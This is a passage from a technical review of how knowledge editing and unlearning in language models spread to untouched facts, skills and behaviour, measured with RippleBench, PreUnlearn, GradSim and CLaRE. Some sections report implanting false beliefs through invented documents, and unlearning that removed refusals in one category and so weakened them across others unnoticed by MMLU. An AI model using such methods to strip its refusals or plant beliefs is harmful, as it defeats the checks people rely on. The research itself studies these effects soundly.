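|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98% | 69% | 98% | 82% |
| ZsRE | 96% | 87% | 95% | 84% |
| MQuAKE | 97% | 60% | 96% | 79% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 78% | 6% | 74% | 44% |

On the first three datasets, the "not" made surprisingly little difference. This may be because the two sentences share a key, since Darrieux's name comes before "is" or "is not" in both.

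Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four datasets, which overstates their results. On Wiki-Counterfact, the methods gave the target word after "is not" in only 4 to 8% of cases with Llama 3. The comparison also needs an unedited model as a baseline. That model might complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", in which case part of the failure would be a general weakness with negation.

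A second test avoids negation by asking the model to judge whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. After MEMIT edits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the new answer to 93% of the direct prompts from Multi-Counterfact but judged only 37% of the corresponding statements correctly.

If the critique is right, an edit's failure to propagate may show only that no fact was really replaced. Suppose a programmer is asked to correct a customer's address but only makes the website display the new address wherever the customer's name appears, leaving the database unchanged. Invoices and delivery routes stay the same because they depend on the database record. This outcome can't be used to judge whether an impact analysis correctly predicted the effects of changing the address. Similarly, if an edit only ties "Syria" to DiCaprio's name, the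 model's failure to answer "Arabic" is not evidence about how it connects citizenship with language.

A shortcut alone does not explain some results. A link between a name and a word cannot by itself produce a correct consequence that uses a different word, yet Huang and colleagues found that edited models answered correctly for 63% of the facts that should change. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, edits also carried over to other names for the same subject at least 87% of the time, so the edit seems to attach to the model's representation of a person, not just to the name's spelling. Real edits may combine a shortcut with enough of the new fact to support some inferences but not others.

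A non-exhaustive search found no direct reply from the developers of these methods. Huang and colleagues did adopt a stricter test for unintended changes from later papers by Wei Liu and several of the same co-authors. The test compares the model's outputs before and after an edit, regardless of whether either is correct. On ZsRE questions that the edit should not have affected, Llama 3's most likely next token stayed the same in 32% of cases with AlphaEdit, 45% with MEMIT and 77% with JNO. This responds to the complaint about weak evaluation but does not test for shortcuts.

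Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) offer more relevant evidence in *Believe It or Not*, although they were not replying to the critique. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether these affected distant tasks. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Edits made with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. Fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the false fact as true often succeeded, and the model defended the fact in arguments.

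So changing a model's weights can implant a fact that spreads to its consequences, at least if the training is broad. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to split each detailed story into single-sentence facts to use it. The invented documents described some of the implications, so the model did not have to infer all of them. The training worked less well for implausible facts. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

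At first, broad training also made the models mention the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by putting a marker at the start of each invented document and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

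## How far does the damage from unlearning reach?

The first prediction from software is that a change affects nearby parts more than distant ones. Unlearning is a better test of this than editing single facts, because RippleEdits only tests facts up to two steps from the edited one, whereas researchers who remove a whole subject have asked models about topics ranging from closely related ones to lists of films.

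### Questions at graded distances

Rinberg and colleagues define the ripple effect as a curve instead of a single score. For each distance *x* from the removed topic, the curve gives the average loss of accuracy:

*ripple effect at x = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over all topics at distance x*

Drawing such a curve requires questions at known distances. RippleBench starts from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. A language model names the main topic of each question, which gives 584 seed topics. A search program that represents every English Wikipedia article as a vector then lists the 1,000 articles closest to each topic. The language model extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them, producing 352,961 different questions in all. An article's distance from a topic is either its position in the list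 (its rank) or the cosine similarity between its vector and the topic's.

The ten articles closest to influenza B virus include the one on influenza A. The article on rhinovirus ranks between 50th and 100th, and the one on herd immunity between 250th and 500th. Articles beyond the 500th have nothing to do with viruses.

The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The original model was accurate at every distance, and every method lowered its accuracy most near the target. Accuracy recovered with distance for nearly all the methods, but some did far more distant damage than others:

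| Method | How it works | Damage far from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Turns the internal vectors for the subject in unrelated directions | Little |
| PB&J | Removes the subject's directions from the internal vectors | Little |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that does not know the subject | Fades smoothly |
| GradDiff | Combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set | Large |
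| TAR | Trains the model to withstand attempts to restore the knowledge | Large |

The other three methods were RMU, a version of RMU with adversarial training, and RepNoise, which makes the model's internal vectors resemble random noise. In general, the methods that suppressed the target most also did the most damage on distant topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods caused non-trivial losses on those topics, which is hard to reconcile with their description of rerouting and PB&J as close to the original model there.

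The design probably makes distant damage look larger than it is. Each method removed the whole field at once rather than one seed topic at a time, and the seed topics lie close together, so an article can be 700th on one topic's list and fifth on another's. The average question appears at nearly eight distances, and the researchers count its loss at all of them. This blurs the curve of damage against distance, but it can't explain the differences between methods, because the researchers tested them all on the same questions.

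### Just outside the target

Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues infer that current methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. If so, an evaluator who checks only the WMDP score could believe that a model has lost its knowledge of a subject when it has lost little more than the ability to answer those questions.

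Other explanations are possible, because the two sets of questions differ in more than distance. WMDP tests specialised hazardous knowledge, while RippleBench tests facts from an encyclopedia, so a model that lost the specialised knowledge could still answer many of the easier questions. When the researchers gave paid online workers a selection of easy RippleBench questions without the relevant facts, the workers got 48% right, well above the 25% expected from guessing. C is also the right answer to 44% of RippleBench questions, so a model that knew nothing could get that score by always choosing C, but would get only about 25% on a balanced test.

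RMU is also hard to explain by wording. Its biology forget set consists of research papers rather than the test questions, so the method has no direct way to learn the questions' wording. The gap also shrinks considerably when the researchers plot the results by cosine similarity instead of rank.

### The same method on other models

A curve's shape seems to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly the same curve, in both height and shape, on Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Rinberg and colleagues report the same for RMU, but they list only Llama 3 and Zephyr for it. They tested the other six methods only on Llama 3.

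This contrasts with the citizenship edits by Halevy and colleagues, which did very different damage in different models. One reason may be that RippleBench averages over hundreds of topics and thousands of questions at each distance, so differences on particular facts can cancel out. The curve also changes during training. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily across saved versions of the model, while with ELM it dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered. Two laboratories using the same method could get different curves if they stop training at different points.

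### Damage by domain

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten domains by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own earlier predictions, but with lower scores for the words it should forget.

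They measured damage mainly by perplexity, which equals exp(−average of log *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each actual token of a text. If it doubles, the typical probability of a correct token has halved. Su and colleagues divided perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. They also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and put them to the Llama models unlearned by gradient ascent:

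| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.2 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.8 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.4 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Damage decreases with distance from the forget set on both measures. The rise in perplexity shrinks gradually, while the loss of accuracy drops sharply at the edge of the forget set and then barely changes, differing by only 0.7 points between the same domain and all others. The model still answered more than half of the questions about the passages it was supposed to forget, so even a fivefold rise in perplexity is far from complete forgetting.

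The average damage followed the same order for both models and all three algorithms. However, the perplexity ratio on the forget set was only 1.05 to 1.65 with NPO and UNDIAL. The models forgot so little in these runs that the results are weak evidence of how far damage would reach if the unlearning had worked. With gradient ascent, the ratio was 12.85 in Qwen and 5.2 in Llama, so the size of the effect can depend heavily on the model.

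Averages also hide large differences between pairs of domains. Su and colleagues measured how unlearning each domain with NPO and UNDIAL affected Llama on every domain they tested. Damage was greater within a domain than across domains, but unlearning some domains harmed the others more, and some domains were more easily harmed whichever one was unlearned. A few individual passages became slightly more predictable after unlearning, while gradient ascent enormously raised the perplexity of many others.

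### Holes that benchmarks miss

Developers usually check for collateral damage with a general benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for failures that such tests miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question, not covered by the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

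The researchers used two methods to find questions that the unlearned model would fail. For "adjacent" questions, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them, with no information about which ones the unlearned model would fail. For "latent" questions, the researchers trained another language model by reinforcement learning. The reward was highest for a valid question that drew gibberish from the unlearned model, with a bonus for variety. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of answers that scored 1. Before unlearning, that share was at most 1%.

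| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Adjacent answers scoring 1 | Latent answers scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 53.5% | 51.6% | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPO with retained data | 53.5% | 53.6% | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 45.7% | 98.7% |

LLMU and GAKL are forms of gradient ascent with added training to protect other knowledge. The first three methods removed 50 examples of harmful answers from Mistral-7B, while RMU removed knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, so RMU's row is not directly comparable with the others.

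The latent percentages show that failures exist, but not how often a user would meet them. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the NPO model could not finish a sentence about catching a butterfly. But the researchers kept only questions that had earned the full reward during the search, so a very high failure rate was almost guaranteed. The adjacent percentages are better evidence of frequency, at least for questions close to the forget set.

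MMLU can miss these failures because it only requires a model to choose a letter. A model may still pick the right letter even when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. RippleBench is also multiple choice, so its curves may understate the damage too.

Where the holes appeared depended on the method. For the three methods other than RMU, the latent questions covered cooking, folklore, history and entertainment, far from the drugs and weapons in the forget set. RMU's holes stayed close to virology and vaccines, even though its search began partly from questions on general Wikipedia topics. The search for the other three began partly from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, which may have steered it towards folklore.

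With LLMU, removing the last few harmful answers did far more damage to adjacent answers than removing all the others. After 600 steps, the model gave harmful answers to only 4% of the forget-set prompts, and just 0.6% of its adjacent answers had the lowest score. By step 740, it gave no harmful answers, but 38.5% of its adjacent answers had the lowest score. In the linear model that Dolgova and Stich analysed, damage from gradient ascent also accelerates with the number of steps. The LLMU results varied a lot between runs, however. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, updating all the weights instead of a small added set, an average of 24% of adjacent answers got the lowest score.

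Adding the discovered questions to the retain set improved the answers to those questions, but a new search found other holes. In each of three rounds, at least 87% of the answers to the new latent questions had the lowest score. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that handle images as well as text.

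The damage looks milder when researchers search for typical changes instead of the worst ones. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had one language model compare answers from before and after a change and describe a difference. A second model then used that description to judge which version had written other answers. The researchers accepted a difference only if those judgements were reliably better than chance.

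They applied this to a version of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposed differences passed for prompts about personality and values. For prompts to continue a text about a person or another named subject, about 10 of 50 passed, because the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave wrong facts or wrote vaguely. Even these differences were slight, and the most reliable one scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

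Ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B changed more. About 41 of the 135 differences and 37 of the 50 passed. The edited model often described entertainers as political figures connected with Albania or the Soviet Union, and one of the edits had used Tirana, Albania's capital, as its new answer. So an edit can also spread to subjects with no visible connection to it, at least when researchers make several in a row.

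### Skills and behaviour far from the target

The clearest exceptions to damage fading with distance involve skills rather than facts. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous knowledge from two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The table shows accuracy for the larger model, which has 14 billion parameters. MATH-500 and AIME are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, including some on biology. R²MU, the researchers' version of RMU, also suppresses reasoning about the removed subject and adds worked mathematics solutions to the retained data.

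| Test | Before | After RMU | After R²MU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.8% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| MMLU | 73.4% | 68.2% | 68.4% |

Unlearning hazardous biology also damaged the model's performance in mathematics, a largely unrelated subject. RMU lowered the model's score by 21 points on MATH-500 and 20 on AIME, and NPO reduced its accuracy to zero on both tests and on GPQA Diamond. This is possibly because a solution takes many steps, so a small disturbance at each one can add up to a wrong answer. The same RMU procedure did not harm the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on MATH-500 (86.0% before and 86.4% after), so the method alone did not determine the damage to unrelated skills here.

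The retained data mattered more than the distance. When that data left out the mathematics solutions, the larger model scored 26% on MATH-500 after R²MU and the smaller one scored 0%. When it included them, the scores were 91% and 84%. That protection may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that also process images and found that R²MU severely damaged their reasoning and sometimes made them repeat "wait". The other methods that changed the weights also reduced general reasoning.

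Changes in behaviour can spread across subjects too. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used unlearning to make two models stop refusing one category of request. The models also refused less often in other categories. In one case, refusals of prompts about social bias fell about as much as refusals in the target category. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, fell by only about a point, so it would not have revealed the change.

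This result is less surprising if the models use many of the same mechanisms to refuse different kinds of request. The researchers would then have removed the same behaviour, even though the topics are far apart. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports this explanation, though it tested fine-tuning, not unlearning. Models trained to behave badly at one task, such as tutoring, still did so when the subject changed, but did so much less when the task changed.

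### Which distance?

For factual knowledge, the distance prediction holds on average. In both RippleBench and PreUnlearn, unlearning does more damage on questions near the target than on distant ones. However, distance alone cannot identify which distant facts a method will damage or guarantee that any are safe. For skills and behaviour, distance between topics predicts damage poorly. Whether the prediction holds also depends on how distance is measured, and researchers have used several measures that disagree.

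Rank, one of RippleBench's two measures, reflects different degrees of closeness for different topics. The 400th article on the list for influenza may still be about viruses, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off the subject. Words with two meanings also cause errors. The article ranked closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name. When Rinberg and colleagues asked workers which of two articles was closer to a topic, the workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time if one article was among the first ten and the other was far away. If both were far away, agreement fell to about 50%, so small differences at the distant end of the curves mean little.

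Unlearning may harm a model's answers to similarly worded questions more than its answers to questions on a similar subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which the damage was greatest for questions with the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones. Unlearning "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", about a Renaissance historian, could therefore affect "When was Donald Trump born?" more than a differently worded question about another historian of the period. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tests for this with questions that copy the form of the forgotten ones but ask about unrelated people, such as how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Together with questions ranging from close to distant in meaning, these exposed over-forgetting that an earlier test had missed.

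The intended and unintended effects of unlearning can also spread to different extents. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), forgetting carried over strongly from the language used for unlearning to others. Damage to facts the model was meant to keep occurred mostly in the language used for unlearning, with small, inconsistent changes in the others. A single measure of distance between languages would not predict both results.

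Distance between examples' internal vectors is the predictor of damage with the most consistent support. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared each retained example's internal vector with those of the forget set and found that closer examples lost more of their original answers. This agrees with Dolgova and Stich's findings in image classifiers and with the MEMIT experiments in GPT-2 XL, where damage was greater for facts with internal vectors similar to those of the edited facts but had no consistent relation to distance in a database.

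Internal distance may explain some of the apparent exceptions. In one of their two models, Mushtaq and colleagues compared the internal vectors for different categories of request before unlearning. The category whose removal had the widest effects overlapped with nearly all the others. The category whose removal had narrower effects overlapped mainly with one other, which was also the one it affected most. This evidence comes from only two interventions and one layer, which the researchers chose because earlier work had linked it to refusals.

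## Can the affected knowledge be identified before the change is made?

An engineer lists the parts at risk before changing a program. To do the same for a language model, a researcher needs to score each fact before any weights change, with higher scores for the facts the change will disturb. Huang and colleagues calculated a few such scores for edits to GPT-J. Three other measures come from work aimed at prediction. GradSim compares gradients, CLaRE compares activations inside the model, and the auditor in PreUnlearn compares texts. All three test the second prediction from software, that the more strongly a part is connected to the changed one, as measured beforehand, the more likely the change is to affect it.

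### Comparing gradients

Qin and colleagues based GradSim on the idea that two facts are connected if they depend on the same weights. For each fact they calculate *g*, the gradient of the model's probability for the answer, which shows how that probability responds to a small increase in each weight. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

*GradSim(x, y) = (inner product of g(x) and g(y)) ÷ (|g(x)| × |g(y)|)*

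GradSim uses the same inner product as the formula for a training step, but divides it by the lengths of the gradients. It therefore shows whether a change to the weights would push two answers the same way, but not how strongly.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, then tested the models on questions from RippleEdits, mainly about popular subjects. For facts that should change, they measured how often the model gave the correct new answer and how much more probable that answer became. GradSim correlated positively with these measures, with a Pearson correlation (how closely points fit a straight line) of up to 0.85. The points form two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. If the successful cluster also has a higher average GradSim, the gap between the clusters could produce much of the correlation, even if GradSim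 cannot rank the facts within either cluster.

For facts that should stay the same, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in probability. The GradSim paper takes this as confirmation that the score is relevant only where knowledge should change. This is a serious gap for impact analysis, because a researcher could use GradSim to estimate whether editing DiCaprio's citizenship will also update the language the model says he speaks, but not whether it will leave his birthplace unchanged. The test may be somewhat too strict. It counts a rise in probability as positive and a fall as negative, so a score that predicted large shifts in both directions could show no correlation.

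The new answer can also be wrong when GradSim is high, as two failures after the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship show. First, edited models ignored the "not" in a negated sentence. The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, and edits raised the probability of the new answer in both almost in proportion. The second failure, which Qin and colleagues call over-ripple, was the answer "Syria" to the question about his language. The edited fact's gradient was much more similar to the gradient for answering "Syria" than to the one for answering "Arabic". In both cases, GradSim correctly indicates where the edited word will appear, although the word is wrong there.

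The paper's abstract links these failures to very low GradSim. That fits over-ripple, where the right answer had low GradSim, and a third case, in which edits to Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, carried over poorly between the two languages. It does not fit negation, where GradSim was high and the edit spread when it should not have.

### Comparing activations

Baser and colleagues designed CLaRE to cost less. For each fact, the model processes the prompt only as far as its last critical layer, the deepest of the middle layers that matter most for recalling facts in noise-and-restore experiments like those on GPT. CLaRE takes the vector *h* at the last token of the subject's name in that layer and compares two facts as follows:

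*CLaRE(i, j) = (inner product of h(i) and h(j)) ÷ (|h(i)| × |h(j)|)*

The vector *h* is the sum of everything the layers have added so far. It is not the key in ROME's formula, although the keys in later layers depend on it.

The score also depends on how the researcher words the prompt. Many of the prompts in the study put the relation first, as in "The place of burial of Audrey Hepburn is", so the vector at "Hepburn" reflects the relation as well as the person. If every prompt about her began with her name, all the facts about her would have the same vector, and CLaRE would be 1 for every pair of them.

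The costs for Llama 3 8B are:

| | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation for each fact | Forward and backward through the whole model | Forward through about a third of the layers |
| Storage for each fact | 32 gigabytes | 16 kilobytes |
| Peak GPU memory | 92 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes |
| Time for each pair | 0.92 seconds | 0.31 seconds |

CLaRE's speed advantage is less certain than the table suggests. It took 0.31 seconds in all seven models that Baser and colleagues timed, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a third of that time was spent comparing two short vectors. Fixed overheads therefore probably account for most of the 0.31 seconds. The reduction in storage matters more. The researchers collected 11,427 facts from RippleEdits, MQuAKE and a third source. The vectors for these facts in Llama 3 take up about 190 megabytes, whereas full gradients would need about 370 terabytes.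 The smaller size makes it practical to score all 65 million pairs of facts.

To test the scores, they made edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods and measured how far other facts moved. One measure is the distance between the model's raw scores for all next tokens before and after the edit. The other is the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer. The table gives the range of Spearman's rank correlations across both measures and all five editing methods.

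| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51 to 0.69 | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.88 |

The choice of facts probably raises these figures. For each model, Baser and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs, each made up of an edited fact and another fact, to cover a broad range of the shifts they had seen after AlphaEdit edits. In a random sample, most facts would probably shift very little, and much of their ranking by shift would be noise that no score could predict. The selection affects GradSim and CLaRE alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either set of figures.

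The paper also reports two different ranges of correlations for CLaRE in Llama 3 without explaining the difference. The main results give 0.80 to 0.88, while a separate analysis of how well each layer's vectors work gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what the paper describes as the same measure, editing methods and pairs. Even the lower figures exceed GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47. The separate analysis also found that the last critical layer does about as well as the best layer in the model. If the critical layers are unknown, a layer a third of the way through the model works nearly as well.

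CLaRE predicts the size of a change, but a large change is not always an error. An edit that raises the probability of a correct answer from 20% to 80% counts as much as one that lowers it from 80% to 20%. A fall from 99% to 60% also counts, although the model would still usually give the same answer. The measures also don't distinguish changes that should follow from the edit from collateral damage.

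A high score also doesn't guarantee a large change. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a score of 0.88, but an edit that moved Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues list six such pairs and describe their shifts as very small, but some of them aren't. One is 2.12, which means the probability of that answer rose or fell by a factor of about eight if the logarithms are natural.

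### Comparing texts

The auditor that Su and colleagues built predicts the damage from unlearning, and it scores sets of passages instead of single facts. It estimates how much of the effect on the forget set will leak to another set:

*damage ratio = log(perplexity ratio on the other set) ÷ log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)*

If unlearning multiplies perplexity by 4 on the forget set and by 2 on the other set, the damage ratio is log 2 ÷ log 4, or 0.5. A ratio of 0 means no damage to the other set, and 1 means as much damage as on the forget set.

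The auditor calculates 80 features of the two sets from their texts, without using the gradients of the model that will unlearn. A small separate model turns each passage into a vector. Some features describe one set, such as the length of its passages, the variety of its vocabulary and how tightly its vectors cluster. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance between their centroids (the averages of their vectors). Standard regression methods then learn to predict the damage ratio from these features.

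The features take little computation, but producing the examples the auditor learns from took 100 unlearning runs for each combination of model and algorithm. Each run left a copy of the model of about 15 gigabytes. A developer who wanted an auditor for a new model might have to carry out many trial runs first.

The researchers trained the auditor on eight domains, used it to predict the damage from forget sets in a ninth, and repeated this until each of the nine had been the test domain. In Llama 3.1, the best regression for each algorithm explained 82 to 85% of the variation in damage. On a tenth domain, kept out of the rotation, the figure was 58 to 87%. The choice of regression can matter a great deal, and a developer would have to make it before knowing the actual damage. For gradient ascent in Qwen2.5, one regression explained 75% of the variation on the tenth domain and another only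 26%.

The distance between centroids was the most informative feature, so Su and colleagues checked whether the centroids alone were enough to predict the damage. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual damage in Llama 3.1.

| Algorithm | Centroids only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

These figures conflict with others in the same paper, which elsewhere reports a rank correlation for the full auditor of 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, using the same rotation of domains. The paper does not explain the difference, and the choice of model cannot account for it, because the higher UNDIAL figures cover both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The 82% of variation explained fits the higher figures better, because it implies a Pearson correlation of at least 0.90, and rank correlations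 are usually not far below that. The auditor's true accuracy is therefore uncertain. The gain from the extra features is more certain, because both columns of the table come from the same test.

### From a ranking to a list of facts

A researcher who wants to check an edit needs a list of the facts it might change, and precision and recall measure how good that list is. Suppose an edit changes 40 of 1,000 facts, and a score computed before the edit flags 100 facts, including 30 of those 40. The list's precision is 30% (30 of 100) and its recall is 75% (30 of 40).

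| | Changed | Did not change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The precision is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, and the recall is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. Choosing 100 facts at random would catch about four of the 40, for a precision of 4% and a recall of 10%. This score would be useful because checking a tenth of the facts would find three quarters of the changes.

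A rank correlation does not supply these figures. Take ten facts and number them by how far an edit moves them, with 1 moving furthest. Only facts 1 and 2 move far enough to change the model's answer. Two scores each put the facts in order of predicted risk, and the researcher flags the top two:

| Order given by the score | Rank correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
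| 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

Both scores put four facts two places away from their true positions, so both have a rank correlation of 0.90. The first still produces a perfect list because it misplaces only facts whose answers stay the same, while the second makes its mistakes at the top of the list, which makes the list useless.

Precision also depends on how common changes are. In the larger example, the score flags 75% of the facts that change and 7.3% of those that don't. In a test sample where half of the 1,000 facts changed, the same rates would give 375 correct flags and about 36 false ones, raising precision from 30% to 91%. So even if Baser and colleagues had reported precision on their selected pairs, it would not apply to an ordinary edit.

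The results suggest a cutoff of about 0.7 for CLaRE scores. Facts below it barely moved, and above it the shifts rose sharply. But the same cutoff flags very different numbers of facts in different models. The most connected fact in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship, scores above 0.7 with 1,257 others, or 11% of the collection. The most connected fact in Llama 3, the name of Poland's head of government, scores above 0.7 with 89 others, or 0.8%. A developer would probably need to use trial edits to set the cutoff separately for each model.

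### A record of earlier damage

Each of the three measures has a rough counterpart among the kinds of software coupling. GradSim is closest to structural coupling, specifically between functions that share a global variable, because it checks whether two answers depend on the same weights. CLaRE, like dynamic coupling, uses data recorded at run time, but it compares vectors instead of counting calls. PreUnlearn's auditor resembles conceptual coupling because it compares texts without examining the system that uses them.

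None of the three uses a history of co-changes, which was the best practical guide in Hassan's replays. A language model has no commits that link one fact to another. Its training text shows which facts people mention together, but that is closer to conceptual coupling than to a record of changes. The nearest equivalent is to make many separate changes to copies of the same model and record which answers each one breaks. A software project's history doesn't include this record of what went wrong.

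Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, built a record of this kind. They corrected mistakes in models of 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, usually one at a time, and checked which of 3,600 earlier examples the corrected model now got wrong. In one case that a human reader would be unlikely to guess, correcting an answer about research methods in public relations made the model stop labeling "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates.

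The simplest prediction uses history alone, and flags any example that earlier corrections broke often enough. A second method trains a small network to turn each example into a vector, so that a large inner product means that correcting one example will break the other. A third adds the history to the second as a starting estimate. Since only 1 to 10% of the examples broke, Jin and Ren scored the resulting lists by F-measure:

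| Test | History only | Trained vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, updating all weights | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| FLAN-T5 Large, updating all weights | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| FLAN-T5 3B, updating a small added set | 41% | 42% | 43% |
| BART0, corrections from new kinds of task | 46% | 35% | 50% |

These F-measures are similar to or higher than those for software, where Hassan's best rule reached 50% and the basic call graph in the study by Musco and colleagues reached 41%, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The result shows that a useful list of what a change will affect can be made beforehand, at least if somebody has already made many similar changes and recorded the damage. However, the changes tested were corrections to answers on language tasks, not edits to single facts.

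Later changes gradually make the record outdated. When Jin and Ren corrected many errors one after another in the same model, precision stayed about the same but recall fell, mostly because the model forgot more and more examples.

### When similarity predicts almost nothing

A second study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024), used larger changes. It fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo, an open model with public training data, on each of 85 tasks and measured how much each copy forgot of about 140,000 documents from that data. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

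They then checked whether similarity between a task and a document predicted how much of the document the model forgot. In the version with 1 billion parameters, it hardly did:

| Measure of similarity | Rank correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.04 |
| Internal vectors | 0.02 |
| Gradients | 0.05 |
| Document gradient and actual weight change | −0.01 |

The failure in the last row is the most surprising, because that method uses the actual change to the weights and doesn't depend on predicting what training will do. It suggests that the first-order formula for a small step does not hold over the 1,000 steps of this fine-tuning. The researchers also compressed the gradients by random projection to save storage, which may have hidden small differences.

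This result seriously challenges the coupling prediction, but several differences may explain why CLaRE did so much better. A fact edit changes a few matrices for one subject, while fine-tuning on a task changes every weight to fit many examples. Averaging a task's examples may also hide the few that matter to a particular document. Baser and colleagues also picked pairs to span the range of effects, which Jin and Ren did not do. PreUnlearn's auditor, too, deals with changes to all the weights, but its forget sets contain only 50 passages on one subject, and it learns how to weigh its features from earlier runs.

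Past damage predicted forgetting much better than similarity. Over half of the variation in the table fits a simple product, in which each task has a strength and each document a fragility:

*forgetting = strength of the task × fragility of the document*

To this extent, the model gets worse on the same documents whatever it learns. Adding two more products of this form raises the share of variation explained to at least 69%. In a comparison of model families on 19 tasks, three such products explained more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia models but only about 65% in the more capable OLMo2, so past results may be a less reliable guide for more capable models.

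For a new task, the method first measures the forgetting of 30 documents or examples, then estimates the rest from earlier tasks with a similar pattern, much as an online shop recommends products based on what similar customers bought. In an instruction-tuned version of OLMo, it reached an F-measure of 58% at predicting which correct answers would become wrong, compared with 6% for guessing. The 30 measurements require a model that has already learned the task, or has at least begun to, so this is not quite a prediction before the change. The method is closer to running a few tests and using the results to decide which others to run. Jin and Ren liken their approach to risk management in software engineering, but they do not use a software impact measure.

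### Do combinations predict better?

The third prediction from software is that several kinds of coupling together predict better than one, provided they find different things. Jin and Ren's first study supports it. Adding history to the trained vectors raised the F-measure by at most 2 points on familiar tasks, but from 35% to 50% on new kinds of task, where the vectors were unreliable.

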